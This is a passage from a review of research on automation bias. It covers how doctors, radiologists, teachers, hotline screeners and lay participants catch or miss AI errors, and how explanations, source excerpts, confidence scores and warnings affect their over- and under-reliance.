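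### Whether a little experience makes it worse

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested whether people who know a little about AI rely on it more than complete beginners or experts do. They ran a survey experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. Participants then usually received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers combined knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into a single index of AI background.

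People with the least background changed their answer after AI advice in an estimated 20% of cases, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they know.

The curve includes changed answers whether the advice was right or wrong, so it measures dependence rather than over-reliance. People with a moderate background may have accepted more good corrections as well as more bad ones. A separate analysis addresses over-reliance more directly. Among people who had done badly in the practice rounds, the accuracy of their use of the advice rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as background increased. This fits the idea that knowledgeable people are better at choosing when to follow AI. However, few participants were at the upper end of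 the index, and only 25 answered both knowledge questions correctly.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) later scored responses to right and wrong advice separately. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey, all aged 25 or under with some university education. When the AI was wrong in the easier rounds, cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8% of the time, compared with 18% for the public group. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and background in AI.

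Background itself had no significant effect, but the analysis tested only for a steady rise or fall and would probably have missed a peak in the middle. The cadets also took the survey in 2025, three years after the public, and AI had changed a lot by then. Their military training may have made them more careful, but the comparison can't show that it did.

Such scoring easily goes wrong. For example, Kahn and colleagues report under-reliance in both groups, with correct advice rejected in about 45% of trials. For that to be true, people would have had to reject around 90% of the correct advice, because only about half of all trials contained any. More likely, the count includes people whose first answer was already right, so they had nothing to change.

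A small programming experiment suggests that knowing the subject helps people oversee AI more than knowing the tool does. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people worked with an AI agent on tasks that sometimes contained hidden defects. They fixed 10 of 36 hidden defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. People who rated themselves more proficient at programming in Python oversaw the agent more effectively. Experience with AI agents was not associated with fixing defects, though the study may have been too small to detect a modest benefit.

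### Rare errors outside the laboratory

All the larger experiments gave people far more wrong advice than a good current model would. Pearson and colleagues used guidance that was wrong half the time, and Marcoccia and colleagues used advice that was nearly always wrong. Shi and colleagues excluded tasks on which a test model scored almost perfectly, including one at 96%, because these left people little room to improve on the AI.

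An experiment with many AI errors can make an aid look useless or harmful when it would help in everyday use. Suppose people caught errors at the rates Shi and colleagues measured, but Sonnet was wrong on only 5% of questions instead of about 35%. Its suggestions would raise people's accuracy from about 74% to about 80%, even though people would still miss more of its errors.

But people might not catch errors at the same rate if errors were rarer. In the earlier flight simulations, participants missed the most failures when the automation's reliability stayed constant. People who rarely see errors also get less practice at spotting them. People may therefore catch a smaller share of errors at work than in these experiments, even though fewer errors get past them in total.

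The findings are also uncertain because most participants were students or people recruited online, often with little to lose from a wrong answer. The payments in the film experiments made people more careful, so greater responsibility might make them even more careful. But online participants may be less tired and hurried than someone at the end of a long shift.

Testing realistic error rates is difficult mainly because it takes so long. If an AI is wrong 2% of the time, each participant has to judge 1,000 cases to see 20 errors. At one minute per case, that is more than 16 hours of work.

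## Over-reliance among professionals

Unlike most participants in experiments on AI advice, hospital radiologists and child-welfare workers have both experience and responsibility, and regulators rely on both. According to BMJ Future Health (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI output before anyone acts on it.

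Researchers have studied professionals in simulated cases and through records of their actual decisions. In simulations, researchers know when the AI is wrong, but mistakes harm nobody, so the results reveal more about expertise than about responsibility. Records from practice cover decisions with real consequences, but they seldom include a reliable right answer against which to judge those decisions.

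### Doctors and a failing program

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether doctors notice when a program stops working properly. Their 48 participants, whom they call physicians, included 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 more experienced doctors. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of a program. They had learned beforehand that the program had been 96% accurate in testing.

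The researchers had actually set the program's recommendations themselves. The program was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the on-screen picture of the sound also came from a different recording, which gave participants another clue that something was wrong.

Half of the participants saw the program's recommendation before they heard each recording. The other half gave their own answer first and could then change it. Their first answers measured unaided performance, which did not decline significantly during the session.

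Participants' final answers were right for 81% of the first ten recordings and 58% of the last ten. From the eleventh recording on, they did better than the program but worse than unaided participants. The program was always wrong on the last ten recordings, and there were only two possible answers, so every mistake participants made there matched its advice. They would have made some of these mistakes without the program, but to do worse than unaided participants, they must also have given up some right answers.

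Answering first did not help participants. On the last ten recordings, those who answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the others. Taken alone, that difference could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.09, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations). Over the whole session, the two groups' results diverged significantly, but in the opposite direction to the one Schlicker and colleagues had predicted.

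Afterwards, only six participants, three in each group, reported noticing that the program had become less reliable. When Schlicker and colleagues asked directly about changes in the program, 18 did. Average trust fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, while the program's reliability fell from 90% to zero. Participants also became less confident in their own answers, and the researchers suggest that participants doubted themselves instead of the program.

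That would have been reasonable at first. Suppose a doctor is right about 75% of heart sounds on her own, and her errors are unrelated to the program's. If the program were 96% accurate, it would be right in 89% of their disagreements. She could still have detected the malfunction by counting how often they disagreed. They would have disagreed on about three of the first ten recordings, four or five in each of the next two sets, and seven or eight in the last. People who answered first could count disagreements most easily, because they had committed to an answer each time, but they noticed the decline no more often than the others.

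The task was harder than practice because doctors normally know more about a patient than age group, sex and where on the chest the recording came from, but easier because they normally have more distractions. Few programs go from 90% reliability to zero within 40 cases, as this one did. Since the sound and picture no longer matched in the last ten recordings, the experiment can't show how people would have responded to wrong recommendations alone.

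### Experience with the task

Experience made no difference in the heart-sounds study, but it has in some studies of medical images. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard set of categories for breast-imaging results. Each mammogram came with a suggested category. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category.

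| Radiologists' experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists did almost equally well when the suggestion was correct, so a hospital that compared its radiologists only on such cases would see little benefit from experience. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still chose the wrong category more than half the time.

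Every reading came with a suggestion, so the figures do not show how many of these mistakes the radiologists would have made without one. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the AI system was simulated. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a newly developed product, so the experiment measured their response to advice they thought came from AI.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* compares how nine readers checked brain scans from 20 cases for aneurysms, weak bulges in blood vessels, with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers, the number fell from 18 to 14. For very experienced readers, it was 19 in both conditions. The pattern is clear, but each level of experience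 apparently included only three people.

Professionals may also find it easier to reject an AI's false alarms than to catch what it misses. In an eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues, the median share of cancers that radiologists detected (sensitivity) fell from 71% to 39% when the AI failed to flag a cancer, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The radiologists also looked at those cases less. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that the same radiologists handled false alarms well.

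The cost model would predict this difference, because checking a mark takes less effort than searching an unmarked image. The failure to look also differs from the "looking but not seeing" of some engineering students in the life-support experiments.

These experiments also had unrealistically high error rates. In Dratsch's main set, 30% of suggestions were wrong. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a six-reader experiment with the same error rate, in which half of the cases were malignant. The researchers take it to show that wrong advice can mislead radiologists, but do not use it to estimate how often this happens in screening.

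### Doctors who saw patients recover

People might correct an AI system if they saw the consequences of following it. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two experiments with 105 and 118 doctors recruited online. Each doctor treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI system had labelled 30 of them highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 less sensitive. For each patient, the doctor decided whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient recovered.

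The labels were meaningless, since both groups of patients responded identically. The drug worked in the first experiment but had no effect in the second. The doctors then rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the recovery rate with the drug minus the rate without it.

| | Effective drug, "high" label | Effective drug, "low" label | Useless drug, "high" label | Useless drug, "low" label |
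|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without it | 20% | 20% | 70% | 70% |
| Patients treated | 89% | 56% | 78% | 37% |
| Doctors' average rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 67.6 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

In the first experiment, each doctor gave the drug to about ten fewer patients with the "low" label. At these recovery rates, about five of those patients would have failed to recover because they were not treated.

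Doctors who followed the labels also saw less evidence that the labels were wrong. In the first experiment, they left only about three of the 30 "high" patients untreated, too few to show how such patients did without the drug. A radiologist who stops checking drafts likewise sees less evidence of their errors. But a lack of evidence can't explain everything, because in the second experiment about 19 "low" patients went untreated and about 11 received the drug, which should have been enough to suggest that the drug made little difference.

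The AI system does not account for most of the error in the second experiment either. Doctors rated the useless drug at 47 even for patients the system had labelled less sensitive. Vinas and colleagues attribute this to an illusion of causality, in which people credit a treatment for recoveries that would have happened anyway. The labels can explain only the 20-point gap between the two groups. None of the experiments tested labels supplied by a person, and the same researchers had earlier found similar behaviour among members of the public shown wrong labels.

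Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the labels may have been sensible. The doctors knew nothing about the disease, nobody had told them whether the system was experimental, and medical training encourages them to follow established classifications. This is a good defence of their early decisions, but a weaker one of how they rated the drug's effect after 60 patients. In the first experiment, neither the doctors' attitudes to AI nor their ratings of this system's reliability predicted how strongly the labels affected treatment, another case in which people's stated views of an aid were a poor guide to how they used it.

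### What an AI label changed for teachers

The professionals in the medical experiments might have been equally misled by the same advice from a person. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) varied only the stated source of the advice. They showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a pupil's exercise with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10, attributed to either a colleague or an AI grading system. A list showed which of the exercise's five parts were correct. For some teachers four parts were correct, so the fair mark was 8, and for the others only one was correct, so it was 2.

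When the proposed mark was too harsh, teachers' own marks missed the fair mark by an average of about 1.4 points if the proposal was labelled as a colleague's and 1.6 points if it was labelled as AI's. The AI label thus increased the error by about 0.20 points, or 14%. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the increase was 0.30 points (confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), or 22%. When the proposed mark was too generous, the average error was about 1.9 points with the human label and 1.8 with the AI label, a difference that was not significant.

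The AI label therefore made teachers slightly less likely to correct an unduly harsh mark, or made their corrections smaller, but teachers were reluctant to correct the mark even with the human label. Accepting the 5 would have meant missing the fair mark by 3 points. On average, teachers removed only a little over half of that error with the human label and a little under half with the AI label.

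Teachers could check with almost no effort by counting the correct parts on the list, so saving time is an unlikely explanation. Some may have thought that a partly correct exercise deserved a 5 for other reasons, especially as they normally consider a pupil's circumstances. They also had little at stake, because no real pupil received the mark and the researchers offered only a €0.50 donation to charity per completed survey.

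Goulas and colleagues attribute the result to how teachers perceived the grader's ability and responsibility. This explanation is shaky because their account of the harsh marks assumes that the AI label made the grader seem more competent, yet they report that teachers considered human graders more able than AI in both situations. Teachers also answered the questions about ability after choosing a mark, so they may have been justifying their choice.

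The AI label had a clear effect among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees, humanities teachers and those who rated themselves highly on technology. It had no clear effect among their counterparts, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped in some comparisons. There is no sign that being comfortable with technology made teachers better at overseeing it.

### Call screeners and wrong risk scores

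A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers observe how professionals responded to wrong advice at work. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide whether to investigate each report of possible abuse or neglect. Since August 2016, a program has given them a risk score from 1 to 20 based on public records about the family. For some time, the program miscalculated some of its inputs, often recording a zero for families that had a relevant history. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later compared the scores workers had seen with the scores they should have seen.

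The program also flagged the highest-risk cases for "mandatory" investigation, although workers could close them with a supervisor's approval. Workers investigated 66% of all flagged cases and 57% of those flagged by mistake, so they overrode 43% of the mistaken flags even though this took extra work.

Workers were better at recognising scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the others. The results of the investigations support these choices, as social workers opened a case for more than half of the families they visited in the first group, compared with 15% in the second. When a score was too high, workers were not clearly less likely to investigate, except among the highest scores.

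After the program's introduction, workers investigated more of the high-scoring cases and fewer of the low-scoring ones, while the overall rate of investigation stayed at about 45%. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore conclude that workers used the scores without following them blindly.

This was easier because workers heard the call themselves and could look up the family's history in a separate data system, which still held the correct information. They had also learned to make these decisions before the program existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who start the job with the program already in place would do as well. Most of the wrong scores were also close to the right ones, so following them often did little harm.

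The records do not show that workers recognised the scores as wrong. A worker who heard an alarming call might have ordered an investigation without considering the score. The comparison also treats the corrected score as the right answer, although it is only the program's prediction. A wrongly flagged family might still need a visit, so the 57% is not an error rate.

The heart-sounds participants had much less basis for judging recommendations than the hotline workers, who could compare their own program's scores with better information. According to a 2026 commentary summarised in Duke Health's *Comment*, useful oversight of medical AI requires knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical ability to intervene. The heart-sounds participants could reject any recommendation and replay the recording as often as they liked, but what they knew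 about the program's accuracy was out of date.

### Following advice selectively

Professionals who override an aid may do so selectively, following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype about the person concerned. This is called selective adherence. In two experiments, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. They followed it no more readily when it came from an algorithm than from a human expert. But in the second experiment, they tended to accept predictions of poor performance for teachers from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether an algorithm or a human expert made them.

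Court records show a similar problem outside experiments. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe Alex Albright's research on bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges receive risk scores for defendants. Judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Judges in counties with a larger white population also followed the recommendations more often. Both patterns helped widen the racial gap in detention after courts adopted the scores, even though judges could still override them.

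In Maryland, human errors had made some sentencing recommendations too light or too heavy. Judges were more likely to follow mistakenly light recommendations for violent offences, but tended to discount those that were too heavy. The Greek teachers did roughly the reverse when AI proposed the mark. Neither group showed a general tendency to accept or reject advice, so a single rate of agreement would not show who benefits from the corrections.

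The hotline records do not show the same racial pattern. Once the program was in place, workers investigated more of the highest-risk cases for both Black and white children, with a slightly larger increase for white children. Investigation rates for these cases were also unrelated to poverty in the family's neighbourhood. Selective adherence is therefore not inevitable when people may override a program, but it is a risk to test for in each workplace.

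### Lung scans over several years

An unusual fault revealed hotline workers' behaviour, but most field records have no such known errors. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) examined 117,063 scans for pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs) that 389 radiologists interpreted in one academic health system. Between 2019 and 2022, the system's eight sites introduced an AI program that moves suspicious scans to the front of the queue and highlights the suspected clot.

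Radiologists agreed with the program in 84% of cases where it reported a clot and in 97% where it did not. They rejected 30% of the clots it reported in the first year and 12% by the second, after which the rate stabilised. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say that radiologists may have learned that the program was usually right or become more willing to defer to it.

The radiologists' 12% rejection rate could reflect over-reliance or under-reliance, depending on how many of the reported clots were real. If 20 of every 100 were false alarms, the radiologists must have accepted at least eight of them. If only five were false, they must have rejected at least seven real clots.

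Radiologists also varied widely around the average. Some rejected half of the reported clots, while others accepted nearly all of them. Agreement was not clearly related to experience, and women were 6 percentage points less likely than men to override a reported clot. These figures do not measure whose judgments were correct.

Other outcomes are somewhat reassuring but not specific enough to rule out over-reliance. Patients' death rates stayed roughly the same after the program arrived, although each radiologist interpreted about twice as many of these scans per month. Missed clots could have increased without a detectable change in deaths, though, because many other things affect survival. The average time from ordering a scan to diagnosis also held steady at 3.6 hours, but most of that time was presumably spent on waiting and preparation, so a radiologist could have halved her time on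 the images without visibly changing the average.

### Why records seldom show checking

Suppose the radiologist's hospital finds that she agreed with her program on 95 of 100 scans. She may have examined every scan before she looked at the program's answer, or she may have looked only at the spots it marked. The hospital's records normally contain the program's output and her final report, and these records would be the same in either case.

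Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues also looked at how often radiologists moved the cursor over the program's alerts. Those who hovered over about 26% of alerts agreed with 91% of reported clots. Agreement was 81% both among those who rarely hovered (8% of alerts) and among those who hovered most (45%). The researchers suggest that those who rarely hovered bypassed the program, while those who hovered most examined its findings closely. But hovering is a poor measure of checking, because a radiologist can study the whole scan without touching an alert, or hover over one without thinking.

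Researchers also need to know whether the final decision was right, but they often learn this for only an unrepresentative minority of cases. Of 35,896 patients whose first scan involved the program, 3.8% had another scan within 30 days. Where radiologists had diagnosed a clot that the program had not reported, neither the radiologists nor the program detected one in 54% of the follow-up scans. The radiologists may have been wrong the first time, or treatment may have dissolved the clot. Child-welfare records have a similar gap, because nobody visits the families whose cases a worker closes.

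Disagreements with an automated aid leave more evidence than unchecked agreement, but hospitals do not always use that evidence. Carey (2026), in *ECR*, describes a congress discussion that year in which the radiologist Sergey Morozov discussed a pilot project that would let radiologists formally reject AI findings. He stressed that someone must then check the rejections. Some audience members worried that a recorded disagreement might count against the radiologist. If radiologists avoid recording disagreements for this reason, the records will overstate how much they agree with the program.

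### Rejecting good advice

Professionals also lose accuracy by trusting themselves too much. On the first ten heart sounds, the program was right 90% of the time, but the participants who used it were right only 81%. They must have rejected about a tenth of its nine correct recommendations if none of them caught its one error, and about a fifth if they all did.

Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, analysed over 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians in four diagnostic studies covering MRI scans, heart tracings, X-rays and endoscopy. Clinicians and AI agreed in up to 81% of cases, but agreement was a poor indicator of whether the AI had improved their decisions. The AI's influence was greatest for X-rays.

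For MRI scans, Campagner and colleagues found strong self-anchoring, the tendency to stick to one's own first answer. Their measure compares the odds that clinicians wrongly kept their first answer with the odds that they rightly adopted the AI's. A score of 1 would mean the two were equally likely, and the MRI score was 6.94. Clinicians therefore lost much of the AI's potential benefit by not letting it correct them.

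Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which 227 radiologists likewise gave AI too little weight when assessing chest X-rays. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reviews similar evidence and suggests that experience may make doctors more resistant to correct advice that conflicts with their first impression. The very experienced readers could have been protected from false alarms on the brain scans by the same confidence in their first impression. Whether this confidence helps overall depends on how often the AI is right when doctors disagree with it.

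Physicians override about half of the warnings that electronic medical records generate from fixed rules, such as those about drug interactions, according to a radiologist quoted by Smithsonian Magazine. A high rejection rate like this doesn't prove under-reliance. If half of the warnings don't apply to the patient, overriding them may be correct. To find out, a hospital would have to review a sample of both accepted and overridden warnings.

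The doctors who classified heart sounds rejected good advice at the start and accepted bad advice at the end. Kahn and colleagues conclude from their research on military cadets that reducing over-reliance does not automatically reduce under-reliance, and that the two may have different causes.

Telling the doctors to trust the program more would have raised their accuracy on the first ten recordings and lowered it on the last ten. If they had always followed the program, they would have been right on 90% of the first ten and none of the last ten. Compared with the accuracy they actually achieved, always following the program would produce more correct answers overall only if fewer than about 13% of recordings came from a period when the program was always wrong. This calculation counts every mistake equally, so the limit would be lower if mistakes during such a period did more harm, for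 example because the program had begun to miss dangerous heart murmurs.

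## Measures against checking effort and over-reliance

A good measure against over-reliance should help users catch more errors without taking too much effort or making them reject much good advice. Designers can make outputs easier to check, direct users to the outputs most likely to be wrong, or require them to think before accepting any. Researchers have often measured how many errors people catch, less often how much good advice they reject, and rarely their workload.

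### Explanations that are easier to check than the task

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account of over-reliance in five experiments with 731 people, who worked with a simulated AI to find the exits of mazes. Some people saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw an explanation. Mazes suit this test because a route can be hard to find but easy to check. If an explanation traces the route, the user only has to see whether the route crosses a wall.

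Explanations did not change how often people followed wrong answers in easy mazes, as in most earlier research, but they reduced over-reliance in harder ones. They also worked better when they were easier to understand. In the fourth experiment, people followed fewer wrong answers when right answers earned them more money. In the fifth, people placed a higher monetary value on explanations when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to understand.

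These results fit the cost model, but few explanations prove that an answer is right, as a correct route through a maze does. Every sentence in an explanation of a diagnosis can be true even if the diagnosis is wrong. The maze results therefore apply best to tasks where the user can test the explanation itself, such as a calculation with its steps written out.

People may also avoid explanations that would help them. In one experiment in *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders and could use an AI system's predictions of who would default. Explanations of these predictions could reveal that the system penalised women and non-white borrowers. Participants whose bonuses depended on repayment sought the predictions but avoided the explanations, although they avoided them less when the explanations hid borrowers' demographics. In a second experiment, participants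 undervalued explanations even when these would have made their decisions more accurate.

### Explanations that persuade

A language model can write a fluent explanation for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how such explanations affected 623 people without medical training. Each person judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a harmless mole or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. They judged every photograph both with and without an AI system that was wrong about two of the 12.

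Everyone saw the system's answer and its stated confidence. Three of the four groups also saw an explanation, which was either a heat map of the image regions that influenced the answer, a set of similar images, or a paragraph written by the language model GPT-4V. The table shows the change in people's accuracy with the system's help, in percentage points.

| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
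|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Language model's explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanations made people follow the system more, whether it was right or wrong. They still produced the largest average gain because the system was right five times out of six. However, overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the types of explanation. If the effects were the same with a less accurate system, people would do better with the written explanation than with the bare answer as long as the system was right more than about 58% of the time. This calculation treats a missed melanoma as no worse than a false alarm.

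Xu and colleagues also asked 153 primary care physicians to name a skin disease from a photograph. The physicians lost almost no accuracy when the system was wrong, whatever explanation they saw, but they had few correct answers to lose, because their first diagnosis without help was right only 11.5% of the time. Their result is therefore weak evidence that expertise is a "firewall", as Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article about the version published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, describes it. Medical students did the same task and deferred to the system more than the physicians did, which is better evidence for the role of expertise.

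Even a neutrally worded explanation can increase reliance. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to predict either someone's income bracket or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, and some also saw an explanation in neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive language. People followed the predictions significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none, but their own answers were no more accurate. An exploratory analysis suggested that much of the increase came from cases where GPT-4o was wrong.

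The extremely persuasive explanations did not clearly increase reliance, perhaps because their exaggerated language put people off, but they did slow decisions. They also took more time than was recorded, because the text appeared word by word and the researchers started timing only when it was complete.

Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem in a field experiment, reported in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*. In the experiment, 228 evaluators screened 48 real entries to a health innovation competition. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 were experts and 156 were not. Some evaluators worked alone, some saw an AI recommendation to advance or reject each entry, and some saw the recommendation with a written explanation.

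Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that AI recommendations without explanations improved decisions. Adding explanations made evaluators follow the AI more often, especially when it recommended rejection, but did not improve decisions. The researchers think the explanations replaced people's own checks. The researchers used an expert panel's decisions as the benchmark, so a rejection counted as wrong if the panel liked the entry, whether or not the innovation would have succeeded.

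An explanation may both help and mislead the same person. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues gave 200 people an AI system's advice on prices, with or without an explanation of which features had influenced it. Explanations made the system seem more transparent, and seeing it as more transparent was linked to giving up fewer correct answers for its wrong ones. But people who found the system more transparent also tended to think it more competent and hold it more responsible for the decision, and both beliefs were linked to giving up more correct answers. The researchers assigned only the explanations at random, so they can't be sure these beliefs caused the over-reliance.

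Developers could instead train explanations according to how they affect people's decisions. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), participants had to tell AI-written text from human writing. With ordinary explanations from a language model, participants did little better than chance. With explanations trained on records of human decisions, they were right 63.8% of the time. Training on decisions simulated by another language model worked less well. That model was right 76.4% of the time with the ordinary explanations, possibly because it could already recognise AI-written text, so its decisions were a poor guide to what people needed.

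### Showing the source instead

A tool can also make checking easier by finding the relevant raw data. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with written explanations, measuring both workload and accuracy. They asked 162 people to judge AI-generated answers to questions about three wildlife conservation articles, such as where a study took place or what it found. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong.

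One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that a search algorithm ranked most relevant to the answer, and the third saw a language model's explanation. The workload score is the average of four of the NASA-TLX scales, each from 0 to 20. The last two rows are estimates calculated from the published averages, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.

| Measure | Full article | Three paragraphs | Explanation |
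|---|---|---|---|
| Time per answer | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Workload | 11.6 | 9.7 | 9.5 |
| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught | about 74% | about 81% | about 40% |
| Correct answers rejected | about 9% | about 16% | about 2% |

Both tools reduced workload by about the same amount, yet people caught about twice as many wrong answers with the paragraphs as with the explanations. A tool can therefore reduce effort without reducing the number of errors people catch. The result depends on whether the tool only saves people the search for evidence or also offers them a conclusion.

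But people shown the paragraphs also rejected more correct answers, possibly when the three paragraphs did not contain enough to confirm an answer. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the three groups, so a company that measured only accuracy and workload might choose the explanations and overlook the wrong answers that people accepted.

The experiment probably exaggerates how gullible people are about explanations. The researchers told the third group that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct. In fact, they had instructed the model to justify the answer, though its explanations sometimes contradicted wrong answers anyway. Someone who believes that a second system has independently checked an answer has a fairly good reason to accept it. This group also couldn't open the article and had little personal interest in the accuracy of the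 data.

The kind of answer also mattered. For short facts, such as a location, accuracy was similar in all three groups. For lists and summaries, people with the full article were more accurate than those with an explanation, and possibly more accurate than those with the paragraphs. Irons and colleagues suggest offering several kinds of support together. For example, users could see the paragraphs first and open the full article if the paragraphs don't settle the question.

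### Confidence scores

Even quick checks waste effort if the outputs are nearly always right. A confidence score can help users choose what to check. Scores are calibrated if they match how often the aid is right. For example, 90% of the outputs with a calibrated score of 90% are correct.

Suppose the radiologist has 100 draft reports, 25 of them wrong, and time to check only 40. The program scores 60 drafts at 95% and the other 40 at 45%. If the scores are calibrated, the first group contains 3 errors and the second contains 22. She checks the second group, and only 3 errors get through if her checks are perfect. If the program assigned the scores at random, she would put in similar effort, but the 40 drafts she checked would contain only about 10 errors, and the other 15 would get through.

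Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, tested how the calibration of an AI system's confidence scores affected 184 people who solved logic puzzles with its help. Calibrated scores raised accuracy by 20% (confidence interval 18% to 23%), whereas miscalibrated scores raised it by only 2% (0% to 4%). People tended to accept wrong recommendations when the confidence score was high, and to reject correct ones when it was wrongly low. Miscalibrated scores can therefore increase both over-reliance and under-reliance.

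Participants also found the system more useful when its confidence scores were high, so a supplier that relied on customer satisfaction might have an incentive to inflate them. However, participants also rated calibrated scores as more useful.

Calibrated scores are a promising way to save effort, but only if they stay calibrated. A program's scores may be accurate at the hospital that tested it but misleading at one with different scanners or patients. Users can't easily detect this, since they would need to know how often outputs with each score were right. The hospital would have to keep checking a sample of outputs, including those with high scores.

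### Warnings

A warning takes a few seconds to read and is easy to add to any aid. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, tested warnings in three experiments on an invented disease. Participants classified pictures of tissue by whether most cells were dark or light. An AI recommended an answer for the first 60 pictures. It was right about 50 of them but always wrong about one type, those with a 60% to 40% split. Participants then classified 25 more pictures without the AI.

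The table shows how often people misclassified the type of picture that the AI always got wrong. For the second experiment, the figures are averages of two subgroups.

| Experiment | What people read beforehand | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 175 students | 20% of recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| | 80% of recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
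| | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| Second, 198 people online | General warning about AI errors | 17% | 14% |
| | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| Third, 243 people online | General warning about AI errors | 32% | 15% |
| | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| | General warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute conclude that designers should emphasise the risk of error rather than accuracy. The first experiment only weakly supports this. People who read that 20% of recommendations were wrong made significantly fewer errors than people who read nothing about accuracy, but only in the second half of the AI-assisted phase. They did not differ significantly from people who read that 80% were correct.

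The general warning helped in the second experiment but had no significant effect in the third while the AI was on. Warned participants still made about eight times as many errors on these pictures as people who never had the AI. Vicente and Matute argue that the warning did make people less likely to keep copying the AI's error after the AI was switched off. At that stage, unwarned people made significantly more errors than the group without AI, while warned people did not. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly, so this evidence is weak too.

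In the third experiment, more than 80% of participants who had AI help said they had noticed errors, whether or not they had been warned. On average, they put the error rate at about 20%, close to the actual 17%, so ignorance of the AI's errors can't explain why the warning failed. They seem to have known that the AI was sometimes wrong, but not which recommendations to distrust.

In the first experiment, people did as well with the warnings as without them on the pictures where the AI was right. This may not hold for harder tasks, because these pictures were so easy that people could reject the AI's advice and still get them right. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bo and colleagues in which a disclaimer that stayed on the screen tended to help people rely more selectively on a language model. Other measures in that study reduced over-reliance but slowed decisions.

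### Nudges for particular cases

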